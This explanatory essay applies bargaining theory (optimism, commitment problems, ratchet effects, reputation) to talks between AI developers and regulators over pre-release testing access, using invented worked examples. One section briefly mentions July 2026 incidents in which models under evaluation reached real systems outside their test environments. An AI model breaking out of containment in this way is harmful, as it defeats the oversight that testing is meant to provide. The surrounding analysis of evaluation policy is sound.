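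## How does optimism about safety make the parties wait?

A developer and a regulator can read the same test report and still expect different things from the model. The developer may expect the next few months to pass without trouble, while the regulator expects an incident. They disagree even though neither is hiding anything and each knows what the other thinks.

Economists usually assume that rational people start from the same beliefs and come to differ only because they see different evidence. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that such people can't go on disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge. Theorists who attribute delay to optimism therefore drop the assumption that the parties start from the same beliefs. That seems reasonable for new AI models, since nobody has a long record on which to base expectations.

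Delay also works differently when the two sides merely disagree about the future. In the screening example, the regulator learned something about the developer's costs from a refusal. Here, neither side learns anything from a refusal, and only events can change their minds.

### When the expected shares add up to too much

Suppose that the model goes through one more trial before the next round of talks, such as a month of use by customers. If the month passes without an incident, the developer will be able to dictate the terms of access. If there is an incident, the regulator will. Write a for the share of the surplus that the developer expects from next month's deal, and b for the share that the regulator expects. With a discount factor of d, the developer accepts no less than d·a today and the regulator no less than d·b. The whole surplus is 1, so no offer can satisfy both if

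d·(a + b) > 1.

The developer puts the chance of a clean month at 0.9, and the regulator puts the chance of an incident at 0.6. Their expected shares add up to 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.8, the developer wants at least 0.72 now and the regulator at least 0.48. That makes 1.2, which is more than there is to share, so they wait. If they agreed on the chance of an incident, whatever it was, their expected shares would add up to 1. Then 0.8 would be enough to satisfy both today, and they could divide the remaining 0.2. (These numbers, like the others in the examples below, are invented.)

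*Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) measures optimism as the amount by which the parties' expected shares add up to more than 1, which is 0.5 here. The parties wait when optimism exceeds (1 − d)/d, where d is the discount factor. This threshold is 0.25 when d is 0.8, about 0.05 when d is 0.95 and about 0.01 when d is 0.99, so very patient parties may wait because of a small difference of opinion.

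Optimism about safety delays a deal only if the safety record will strongly affect its terms. Suppose the developer would get 70 percent of the surplus after a clean month and 30 percent after an incident, and the regulator would get the rest. With the same beliefs as before, the developer expects 0.66 of the surplus and the regulator expects 0.54. These shares add up to 1.2, or 0.96 after discounting, which is less than the whole surplus they could divide now, so they settle.

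William Landes and Richard Posner used this reasoning in the early 1970s to explain why some lawsuits go to trial. In a version that Steven Shavell published in 1982, a case goes to court if the amount the plaintiff expects to win exceeds the amount the defendant expects to pay by at least their combined legal costs. A plaintiff who expects $60,000 and a defendant who expects to pay $40,000 will settle if a trial would cost them more than $20,000 between them. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, treats private information and such differences of belief as separate causes of failed settlements, either of which is enough on its own.

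### What a run of clean trials does

The two sides will revise their beliefs as trials go by. Statisticians often describe a belief about an unknown chance with a Beta distribution, which works like a tally. Someone whose belief about the chance of a clean trial is Beta(9,1) reasons as if they had seen nine clean trials and one incident, so they put the chance that the next trial is clean at 0.9. Each new trial adds one to the count of clean trials or the count of incidents.

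In this example, the developer starts from Beta(9,1) and the regulator from Beta(2,3), so the regulator puts the chance of an incident at 0.6, as before. The table shows how the condition for waiting changes if every trial is clean and the discount factor is 0.8.

| Clean trials so far | Developer's chance of a clean trial | Regulator's chance of an incident | Sum | Sum × 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
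| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 1.35 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 1.26 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 1.23 | 0.99 |

After five clean trials, the condition for waiting no longer holds and the two sides settle. The regulator still thinks an incident is more than four times as likely as the developer does, but this disagreement is no longer large enough to justify another month's delay.

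Incidents would take much longer to bring the two sides together. There would have to be 17 in a row, because the developer's starting tally is twice the regulator's, so each new trial changes the developer's mind less. The delay ends soonest when the evidence goes against the side with the weaker convictions.

This one-step calculation is simplified in that it assumes each trial would settle the whole dispute, so it leaves out what the parties would do in later rounds. Parties who look further ahead can behave quite differently.

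### Why lasting optimism leads to a quick deal

In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003), Yildiz gave Rubinstein's players different beliefs about who will make the offers in later rounds. Bargaining power in these models comes from making the offer, because the side that makes it can keep whatever the other would lose by waiting. Both sides are optimistic if each expects to make more of the offers than the other thinks it will. In access talks, making the offer loosely corresponds to having the stronger bargaining position.

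In one of Yildiz's examples, the talks can last four rounds, after which nothing is left to share. Each side is certain that it will make every remaining offer. Take a surplus of 100 and a discount factor of 0.7, and work backwards:

- In round four, whoever makes the offer takes everything.
- In round three, each side expects 100 a round later, which is worth 70 to it now. Together they want 140, so they wait.
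- In round two, each side knows that round three will bring no deal, so its 100 is two rounds away and worth only 49. Together they want 98, and a deal is possible. The side making the offer gives the other 49 and keeps 51.
- In round one, each side expects to be the one that gets 51 in the next round, which is worth about 36 now. Together they want about 71 of the 100, and they agree immediately.

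Both sides are as optimistic as they can be, yet there is no delay. Each knows that the other will still be stubborn next month, so even the side with the upper hand will have little to win then. Yildiz proves that, in general, there is no delay if both sides know that their optimism will last long enough. With a discount factor of 0.8, five more rounds of optimism are enough, however strong it is. Earlier writers had found delay because their models ended after two rounds. A nearby deadline does cause delay, and optimistic players then wait until the last round before it, as Yildiz (2011) reports in *Bargaining with Optimism*.

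The theorem assumes that the two sides know each other's beliefs, that what happens in one round doesn't change what they expect of later ones, and that their optimism concerns the share they will get in a future agreement. A developer that expects a new government to abolish the testing requirement is optimistic about an outside option instead, and it may wait for the change however stubborn the regulator is. The theorem also covers only two parties. Yildiz credits Ali (2006) with showing that lasting optimism can cause some delay among three or more. European access talks may involve more than two parties with a say, so this exception could matter there.

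### Waiting to persuade

In the later paper, *Waiting to Persuade*, both sides can learn from what happens. A developer that is sure its model is safe must also expect the evidence to show this. If the regulator is still open to persuasion, the developer can expect the evidence to persuade it soon, and may think that worth waiting for. The regulator may wait for the same reason, expecting the evidence to change the developer's mind.

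As in the table above, each side keeps a tally, but now both look ahead to all later rounds. Suppose the developer thinks it has a 0.8 chance of having the upper hand in any round, the regulator puts its own chance at 0.7, and each tally starts with ten entries. The two chances again add up to 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.99 per round, Yildiz's equations imply that the two sides will wait nine rounds and then agree, whatever has happened by then. At that point their expected shares still add up to 1.26. Under the one-step condition, they would have waited until round 485.

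The parties stop so early because their learning slows down. The first few trials change a tally of ten a good deal, but each later one changes it less. Soon neither side expects to change the other's mind fast enough to make another round worthwhile, so they settle even though they still disagree.

With a discount factor of 0.8, the same two sides would agree immediately, but the one-step condition predicts a wait of ten rounds. The condition can greatly exaggerate the delay, so although it is useful for checking whether beliefs are far enough apart to cause delay, it is a poor way to estimate how long the delay will last.

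Yildiz also calculates limits on how long the delay can last. If the two sides discount the future by 10 percent a year and start with an optimism of 0.5, they settle immediately when their optimism would take five years or more to fall by half. If it would take one year, they settle after between three and a half and fifteen months. If their optimism would vanish almost overnight, the delay is very short. Long delays happen only when the parties expect evidence to reduce their disagreement within a period worth waiting for, and evidence about a newly released AI model plausibly arrives at about that speed.

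The developer and the regulator know from the start when they will settle, but not on what terms. They also know that any terms they reach would have been worth more on the first day. But they expect different terms, so they can't agree to either set then. In models of private information, by contrast, delay is possible but not certain, because some types of developer accept the first offer.

The fixed date of agreement depends on two assumptions that access talks may not satisfy. First, the two sides must hold their beliefs equally firmly, unlike the two sides in the table. If one is more stubborn, the date may depend on what happens during the talks. Second, learning must slow down steadily, but a developer that releases a new model every few months may keep giving both sides something new to learn about. Yildiz notes that when learning speeds up again, parties who would have agreed earlier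 may start to wait. A regulator that has nearly settled over one model might therefore hold out when a more capable one is about to appear, although nobody has shown that this happens.

### Experiments on self-serving bias

The best-known experiments on whether real negotiators are optimistic use a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist demands $100,000 from a car driver. In Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, pairs of participants played the two sides. Lecture notes by Autor (2006), *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describe the design. Both players read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew that the other had read them. Before negotiating, they guessed how much a judge had awarded based on this material, and a guess within $5,000 earned a $1 bonus. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five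 minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, with each $10,000 in the case worth $1 in real money. If they didn't settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

In a series of bargaining experiments, half the players learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before reading the testimony, and half learned afterwards. The facts, the stakes and the bargaining rules were the same for both groups, which separates the effect of optimism from other explanations. Players who already knew their side could read the evidence in its favour, and they settled less often. Across the experiments, plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as large, on average, as defendants did.

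*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a repeat of the experiment in a computer laboratory. Players who knew their roles from the start again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well each hypothesis predicts the data, favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication a success because the results were in the same direction as the original. The difference in size is a good reason not to apply the original figures to other settings.

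In a later experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (*Creating Convergence*, 1997) tried to reduce the bias. They gave the same case to 98 business students, who earned points towards their grade. In one group, each student had to list the weaknesses of their own case before the talks.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
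| Average number of five-minute periods used | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average gap between the two predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |

Nine pairs failed to settle in one group and one pair in the other, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference is large. The two sides' predictions of the award differed by $41,800 on average in pairs that failed to settle, and by $6,562 in pairs that settled. In earlier work by the same researchers, just telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected the other side to be biased and thought themselves immune, which is very close to what Yildiz assumes about optimistic bargainers.

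These experiments test the two-period theory, in which a judge eventually decides. The players learn nothing new about the judge during their 30 minutes, so they have no reason to wait in order to persuade each other. Babcock and colleagues also acknowledge that real litigants may care about precedents, and that students who have just listed the weaknesses in their case may guess what the experimenter hopes to see.

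Research on how long disputes last is a little more relevant to delay. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports experiments in which the parties' biases strongly predicted how long strikes lasted. The parties also remembered more of the information that favoured their own side. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found the same kind of bias in professional negotiators' judgments of fairness.

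Outside the laboratory, researchers can often see how a dispute ended but rarely what either side believed. Lawyers' predictions lean towards their own clients, according to work reviewed by Spamann (2024), but this may be because lawyers choose the side they already favour. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites Merlo and Tang's 2019 study of malpractice suits among the research on settlements that fail because both sides expect to win.

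Some evidence goes against optimism as an explanation. Yildiz (2010) reports that Henry Farber and Max Bazerman concluded in 1989 that it can't explain how often parties settle before arbitration. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can choose any outcome, while in final-offer arbitration they must pick one of the two sides' offers. An optimist who expects to win outright should be keener to go to final-offer arbitration, but Yildiz notes that more disputes settle under that rule.

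### What should the July 2026 incidents have changed?

None of these experiments involved AI developers or regulators. Most of the risk ratings that developers publish don't fill this gap, because they usually describe how much harm a model's capabilities could do, or how much risk remains after safeguards. A developer can rate a model as highly dangerous and still be confident that nothing will go wrong while the developer is in charge. To check the condition for waiting, we would need the developer's estimate of the chance of an incident in the next few months, and its view of how an incident would change the terms of access.

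In July 2026, incidents in which models under evaluation had reached real systems tested the developers' belief that they can contain a dangerous model while they study it. Such an incident, if anything, supports a high rating for dangerous capabilities, but it counts against a low rating for remaining risk if that rating relied on containment.

The developers had more reason to change their minds than the regulators, since an incident should most surprise the side that thought it unlikely. But this may not bring a deal much closer. In the Beta example, one incident lowers the developer's estimate of the chance of a clean trial from 0.90 to 0.82 and raises the regulator's estimate of the chance of an incident from 0.60 to 0.67. The sum falls only from 1.50 to 1.48, and the two sides still wait. The incident mostly changes the terms they would accept, with the developer demanding less and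 the regulator demanding more.

An incident could also shift the developer's belief much further than the tally implies, because the tally counts it as one more result of the same kind as the earlier ones. A developer that finds a hole in its test environment may realise that its clean trials proved less than it thought, and start a new tally. Its confidence could then fall far enough for the parties to agree immediately.

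The developer could just as well decide that the incident doesn't count, because the fault lay in the test set-up, which its engineers have since repaired, and not in the model. The regulator might still count it in full. The developer would then stay at 0.90 while the regulator moved to 0.67, so the sum would rise to 1.57 and the incident would have pushed them further apart. The experiments suggest that this is a real danger, since Babcock and Loewenstein trace the bias to people evaluating information selectively.

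Regulators also had something to learn from the incidents. An agency that wants to test a dangerous model on its own machines has to ask whether it can contain the model any better than the developer can. If it can't, testing is riskier for everyone and the surplus from an access deal is smaller. This reasoning doesn't show whether the incidents sped up European access to any model.

### Is the confidence real?

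A developer may call its model safe without believing it, and a regulator may exaggerate its fears. In Yildiz's models, a side does better when the other knows it is optimistic, so a side whose beliefs are private information has an incentive to build a reputation for optimism. The talks then involve screening and signalling again. Yildiz expects optimism and private information to reinforce each other and lengthen the delay.

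In the laboratory, the players do seem to believe their biased predictions. They were rewarded for accuracy, although the $1 bonus is a weak incentive. Spamann, in a review of the research on lawyers, notes that the bias persists after people give up their role, when they no longer have a motive to distort their view. The survey evidence is weaker on this point, because negotiators may tell a researcher what they would tell the other side. Autor lists such strategic statements among the limitations of the study of teachers' unions.

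For AI, the most useful data would be forecasts that developers and regulators wrote down privately before the talks began. If a developer's staff put the chance of an incident at 30 percent while its negotiators said 10 percent, the developer was at least partly feigning confidence. What a company tells its insurer would also help, because it can lose its cover if it understates a risk. Former employees could say what they now expect. If the laboratory finding applies here, real optimism should persist after people leave a company, though those who leave may have been less optimistic to begin with.

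A developer's response to an offer can also be evidence of how confident it is. A developer that believes the chance of a clean month is 0.9 should welcome a deal that starts access today and bases the terms on next month's record. It would expect 0.9 of the surplus from such a deal, against 0.72 from waiting, and the regulator would expect 0.6 instead of 0.48. A developer that turns it down may be less confident than it claims, or it may doubt that the regulator would keep to the deal after a clean month.

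## Why can neither side trust the other's promises?

A deal that bases the terms of access on next month's record is worth signing only if both sides will stick to it once they have seen the record. Similarly, a regulator's promise to keep secrets and a developer's promise to wait for results are useful only if they will be kept. If each side can see that the other will have good reason to break its promises, they may reject a deal that would benefit both if they kept it.

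### When one side will be stronger tomorrow

Political scientists developed this idea to explain wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is that nobody can enforce the settlement. Suppose a state's rival is growing stronger. The rival would like to promise not to use its new strength to demand more, but nothing would stop it from breaking that promise later. The declining state may therefore attack while it still can. According to Fearon, it fears the peace it would have to accept later, and it need not expect an attack or misjudge its rival's motives, nor does the rival misjudge its motives.

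Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found one condition behind several problems of this kind. Two sides share a stream of benefits, and each can secure part of it by acting alone, but doing so destroys some of the total. The surplus is the total minus what each side could secure alone. Agreement fails if the amount one side could secure alone is about to grow by more than the surplus.

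In an invented example, access is worth 1 per quarter to the developer and the agency together. With a quarterly discount factor of 0.95, it is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 in total. The developer could sign a long contract with a private testing firm, which would bring the developer 14 and the agency 3. The other 3 would be lost because the firm lacks the agency's classified knowledge. From next quarter, a new law will let the agency insist on its own tests unless the developer already has such a contract. With that power, the agency could be sure of getting 10.

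The agency can offer the developer everything that access brings this quarter, which is 1, to keep it from signing with the firm. From next quarter the agency won't settle for less than 10 of the 20, so it can credibly promise the developer only the other 10, worth 9.5 today. The offer totals 10.5, so the developer prefers the private contract at 14, although a lasting split of 15 for the developer and 5 for the agency would have suited both. In Powell's terms, the agency's position improves by 0.95 × 10 − 3 = 6.5, which is more than the surplus of 3. If the law were weaker and the agency could be sure of only 6, its best credible offer would be 1 + 0.95 × 14 = 14.3, and the developer would accept it.

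Powell argues that commitment problems can explain long stand-offs better than private information does. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually know a good deal about each other, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Learning more can even end talks, as in 1939, when the British government became surer of what Hitler wanted and less willing to give it to him. If an agency and a developer still can't agree on access when they negotiate over their fourth model, ignorance of each other's costs is probably not the main reason.

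The parallel with war is imperfect, since developers and agencies can sign contracts and go to court. But a court can't do much about a breach that nobody can prove, and a government can change the law. Powell mentions that one Congress can't bind another. The head of a testing agency is in an even weaker position, because a new minister may overrule their promises.

### Can an agency keep a secret?

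When the American diplomat Averell Harriman assured Nikita Khrushchev that arms inspectors would not spy, the Soviet leader replied that if there is cheese in the room, you can't stop the mouse from going for it. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) uses the exchange as an example of a commitment problem that blocked inspections. A developer might have the same worry about government testers, because the government may have AI projects of its own and a tester may later take a job with a competitor.

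The usual response to a broken promise is to stop dealing with whoever broke it. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. A leak of model weights is fairly similar. The developer survives, but it can't make the weights secret again, and refusing access to its next model does little to make up for the loss. A leaked test report does less damage, so the threat of refusing access next time is a stronger deterrent.

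Hardware could reduce the need for trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe secure areas on a chip that run only code both sides have approved, so that neither sees the other's sensitive data. They doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-funded state attacker. They write about agreements between governments, but a developer also has to worry that foreign spies will break into the agency's systems, which the agency's promise of discretion can't prevent.

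The agency may also have to promise not to pass its findings to enforcers or other governments. Suppose it discovers that a model is much more useful for cyberattacks than the developer has said. The agency promised discretion to get access, but now it may gain more by telling the enforcement authority, or an allied government that is about to buy the model. The law may even require it to. Even officials who made the promise sincerely may lack the power to keep it. To keep such a promise, the European AI Office would have to withhold its testers' findings from its own enforcement staff. It isn't obvious that a regulator should make this promise, since the people at risk from the model would want somebody to act on the findings.

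### Asking for more next time

A developer that makes access look easy can expect the agency to want more of it. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) examines this problem in central planning, where a planner doesn't know how much a firm can produce and sets a more demanding schedule after a good year. Firms expect this, so they produce less than they could. The paper assumes, realistically, that the planner can't commit in advance to a procedure for revising the schedule.

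A developer might be able to prepare a helpful-only version of its model in three days. If it does, the agency will write a three-day deadline into the next agreement, so the developer takes three weeks to avoid being held to that pace. This delay won't shrink with practice because it is deliberate, though it looks like a practical problem to an outsider.

The earlier screening example shows how strong the effect can be. Access cost the developer either 1 or 4 and was worth 6 to the regulator, who didn't know the cost. Suppose the developer now releases three models, one per quarter, and the regulator makes a single offer for each. The discount factor is again 0.95. If a low-cost developer reveals its cost on the first model, it will get only 1 for each of the other two and gain nothing from them. If it refuses the first offer and is taken for a high-cost developer, it will get 4 for each,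 a gain worth 3 × (0.95 + 0.90), or about 5.6, today. To make up for losing that gain and to cover its cost of 1, the first offer would have to be about 6.6, which is more than access is worth to the regulator. A high-cost developer would also accept 6.6 and then refuse the low offers that followed, so the regulator can't use any first offer to tell the two apart.

*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) proved a similar result for a firm whose ability is private information. Whatever incentives the other side offers in the first period, firms of different ability end up behaving alike. Greater patience doesn't solve the problem. *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect* (Gerardi and Maestri) models a firm and a worker, where the firm can commit only to short contracts. If both are very patient and productive workers are unlikely enough,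 the firm offers everyone the same contract and never learns who is productive. If productive workers are likely, it dismisses the unproductive ones at the start. An agency in the second position would demand so much that high-cost developers walked away.

A concession can also strengthen the agency directly. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns expected him to use the advantage to press for more, and the refusal may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. An agency that has the weights on its own machines is similarly better placed to demand documents and staff time, because it can already test without the developer.

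Powell shows that this kind of bargaining need not break down if each concession shifts power only a little. In his model, if a conflict destroys a fraction k of the benefits, a single concession makes conflict certain only if it raises one side's chance of winning by at least k/(1 − k). When k is 20 percent, that threshold is 25 percentage points. A developer can hand over documents a few at a time, but it can't do the same with weights, since a partial set is of little use to testers.

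### Who prepares first?

Both sides have to prepare for testing, and whichever spends money first may lose some of it if the other then reopens the terms. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Suppose a developer can spend 3 on a test room and software built around one agency's tools. This would make access worth 5 more to the two sides together, a net gain of 2. Once the developer has paid, the agency can reopen the terms. If they then split the 5 evenly, the developer gets 2.5 after spending 3, a loss of 0.5.

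Agencies face the same problem. After a team has spent two months writing tests for one developer's system, the developer can cut the test window from three weeks to one, knowing that the tests are of little use elsewhere. Either side may therefore wait until the terms are final to start work it could have done during the talks.

### What will the developer do after the launch?

A developer has the most reason to cooperate before a launch, when it may want the agency's technical help and goodwill. Once the model is on sale, the agency has less to offer, and by the time the next model is ready, the developer may have enough customers to do without an outside check. It may also promise to wait for test results, then have a reason to break that promise when a competitor announces a release date. If the results are bad, fixing the model costs money, and the developer keeps the good publicity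 from allowing the test whether or not it makes the fixes. An agency that expects all this will ask for as much as it can before the launch, which makes the talks harder when there is little time left.

Developers have mostly avoided binding detail in their public pledges. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would have their models tested internally and externally before release. The promise covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. It set no length for the tests and did not require the companies to hold back a model that did badly. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and considers outside evaluations "as appropriate". The companies accepted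 no penalty for breaking either set of promises.

This is roughly what Fearon would predict, because parties that don't expect to be able to enforce an agreement have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms. They may not talk at all, may discuss how to make enforcement possible, or may sign something vague for political reasons. He also cites an argument by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that states cooperate only as deeply as they think they can enforce. A more charitable explanation for the pledges is that nobody knew in 2023 how long a proper test would take or what should count as a failure, so precise promises might have been foolish.

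Anthropic had made a firmer promise in 2023, when it introduced a policy under which it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace of development, and the world might end up less safe.

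Anthropic may well be right about that, which makes this a commitment problem. Its values need not have changed. The pledge was easy to make while a pause seemed remote, and harder to keep once competitors were close enough to benefit from one. Since Anthropic could rewrite the policy without anyone's consent, nothing held it to the pledge when its judgment changed. I wouldn't infer too much about evaluation access from this, because the pledge concerned pausing and Anthropic had made it to the public, not to a regulator. Anthropic also announced the change openly, which suggests that it attached some value to its word.

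### Terms that will govern later models

If the parties do solve the problem of trust, they have a new reason to delay, because an agreement that will last for years makes its terms matter more. In Fearon's 1998 model, two states must first choose between two deals. Each prefers a different one, and whoever gives in first gets the worse deal. Once they agree, either could gain for a while by cheating. If both care a lot about the future, cheating is less tempting because they have more to lose, but both also hold out longer for the better deal because it is worth more to them.

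Take a clause that is worth 1 to whichever side wins it, for each quarterly release. It might settle whether testers always get the helpful-only version. With a discount factor of 0.95, it is worth

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

A side loses 3 for each quarter without an agreement, the amount it would get by accepting the other side's terms. If it knew the other side would give in after five quarters, it would be willing to wait, because it would lose about 13.6 and win a clause worth about 15.5, both in present value. It wouldn't wait six quarters. If the agreement covered only the next four releases, it wouldn't wait even one quarter, because it would lose 3 to win a clause worth 2.7 over the remaining three releases.

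In the model, neither side knows when the other will give in. Each side must be indifferent between waiting and giving in, so the other's chance of giving in each quarter, multiplied by the value of the clause, has to equal what the side loses by waiting that quarter. If the clause is worth 20 and each side loses 3 a quarter by waiting, that chance is about 15 percent. The table gives the expected wait for three discount factors. Its last column covers cheating, assuming that a side that secretly breaks the agreement gets 5 a quarter instead of 3 until the other finds out, and nothing after that.

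| Discount factor per quarter | Value of the clause | Expected wait if nobody gives in at once | How long a breach must stay hidden to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | under 1 quarter | 5 quarters |
| 0.95 | 20 | about 3 quarters | 18 quarters |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 17 quarters | 92 quarters |

The waits depend heavily on there being only two possible deals. Fearon admits that bargaining theory gives no clear answer if the parties can propose any compromise. Access talks probably fall between these two cases, since the parties can compromise on the number of days but hardly on whether testers get the helpful-only version. A developer negotiating with several governments can also leave out the one that holds out longest, which makes holding out less attractive.

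### When does a long relationship help?

Fearon was arguing against political scientists such as Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, who took a more hopeful view of repeated dealings and explained cooperation between states by the threat of retaliation. For example, a state leaves its rival's spy satellites alone because the rival could respond by shooting down the state's own satellites. Likewise, an agency that leaks a report may get no access to the next model, and a developer that ignores a finding may face a public warning. Regular contact also lets each side check whether the other kept its earlier promises.

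The research Fearon reviews gives this view some support. States mostly comply with their agreements, and Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne found little sign that fear of cheating hampered the economic negotiations at the Bonn summit of 1978. But such studies look only at talks that took place, and there may be no serious talks where nobody believes a deal would hold.

Which effect is stronger depends largely on how quickly a breach is discovered. If breaches are usually discovered within a year, the agreement in the table is safe at a discount factor of 0.80, and more patience only lengthens the wait. If discovery takes three years, cheating is worthwhile at 0.80 but not at 0.95. The extra patience then makes an agreement possible, which is worth a wait of about three quarters. So a longer relationship should help most with promises that are hard to check, such as keeping findings from other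 ministries. It should do more harm where compliance is easy to check, as with the length of the test window, particularly if a developer can keep selling its model during the talks. A single breach involving the weights may do so much damage that no amount of future business makes up for it.

In the 1950s the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections, and American officials regarded arms control agreements without them as unenforceable. Fearon says the talks of that decade were not serious, though he adds that many of those officials preferred an arms build-up anyway. Reconnaissance satellites then made it possible to check some limits. In the talks that led to the 1972 treaty, the main obstacles were disagreements over which missiles would count and who would back down. Fearon also notes that states usually settle short-lived matters quickly, such as a joint intervention in currency markets,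 while border disputes can last for decades. He offers this only as a rough comparison, because it is hard to measure how much a government cares about the future.

Developers and regulators can lower the stakes by signing for one model at a time, or by agreeing to revisit the terms, as the American testing centre and the companies have since done. Shorter agreements give both sides less reason to hold out over a clause. But at every renegotiation the agency can use what it learned last time, and a developer that expects this has a reason to appear slow from the start.

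## Why do parties hold out, and why do deals come at deadlines?

A developer that works slowly on purpose can still speed up later, and the regulator knows it. A negotiator sometimes does better by giving up the freedom to yield. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. He makes a binding bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying. A seller who knows about the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

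The seller can defend herself by paying the third person a modest sum to release the buyer, or by committing herself first. If each side commits before hearing that the other has, as Schelling imagines for two people who bargain by letter, there is no sale, although both wanted one.

Real negotiators use looser versions of the bet. Union leaders stir up their members behind a wage demand before talks, so that they would lose their posts if they settled for less. In access talks, a minister could announce that testers will always get the helpful-only version of a model, and a company's board could forbid its negotiators to hand it over. If both happened at about the same time, the talks would deadlock.

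Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 that even careful negotiators may not avoid this risk. In his model, nobody knows when making a demand how much they will lose by backing down. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), every equilibrium in this model carries some risk of disagreement when large losses from backing down are unlikely.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. A regulator and a developer would split a surplus of 1 evenly if both kept quiet, but either can publicly demand 0.8. A side that does so has a 20 percent chance of being unable to back down, because voters or investors turn out to care whether it does. Otherwise, it can back down without penalty. A stuck side gets its 0.8 if the other can still give in. If both are stuck, they get nothing, and if neither is, they split the surplus evenly.

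| | Other side keeps quiet | Other side demands 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Demand 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Each side does better by making the demand, whatever the other does, so both make it. They each end up with 0.48 instead of 0.50, and 4 percent of such talks deadlock. If the chance of being unable to back down were above 60 percent, a side that expected the other to make the demand would not make it too. Both sides take the risk when they think they can probably back down.

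### A reputation for never yielding

A negotiator can also gain by just appearing unable to back down. In Abreu and Gul (2000), *Bargaining and Reputation*, each side might be an unyielding type that always demands the same share and refuses anything less. A flexible side imitates this type, because once it shows that it is flexible, it ends up accepting the other side's terms. This produces a war of attrition like the one in Fearon's model, except that each side looks more likely to be unyielding with every month of waiting.

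The rate at which the sides concede follows from a comparison that each of them makes. Call the sides i and j, their demanded shares a_i and a_j, and their discount rates r_i and r_j. (A discount rate of 5 percent a month corresponds to a monthly discount factor of about 0.95.) If j concedes now, it gets what i's demand leaves over, 1 − a_i. Waiting a short time t costs j about r_j(1 − a_i)t. In that time, i concedes with probability L·t, where L is i's rate of concession. Side j then gets a_j instead of 1 − a_i, which is an improvement of a_i + a_j − 1. For j to be willing either to wait or to concede, the cost and the expected benefit must be equal:

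r_j(1 − a_i) = L(a_i + a_j − 1),

and so

L = r_j(1 − a_i) / (a_i + a_j − 1).

How quickly i concedes thus depends on j's impatience, since a more impatient j will keep waiting only if i is more likely to concede soon. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, explains why no other pattern of concessions can be an equilibrium.

Suppose the regulator and the developer each demand 70 percent of the gains from a deal, each has a discount rate of 5 percent a month, and each has a 10 percent chance of being unyielding. Each side then concedes at a rate of 0.05 × 0.3 / 0.4, or 3.75 percent a month. Since a concession by either side produces a deal, deals come at twice that rate, or 7.5 percent a month.

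| Months of waiting | Chance that there is still no deal | Chance that a side still holding out is unyielding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 12 | 41% | 16% |
| 24 | 17% | 25% |
| 48 | 3% | 60% |
| 61 | 1% | 100% |

The average wait is about 13 months. Every flexible side concedes within about 61 months, so if neither side has conceded by then, both are unyielding and they never agree. A flexible side expects to get 0.3, the same as if it conceded on the first day. Two flexible sides therefore expect 0.6 between them, and the remaining 0.4, the whole amount in dispute, is lost on average.

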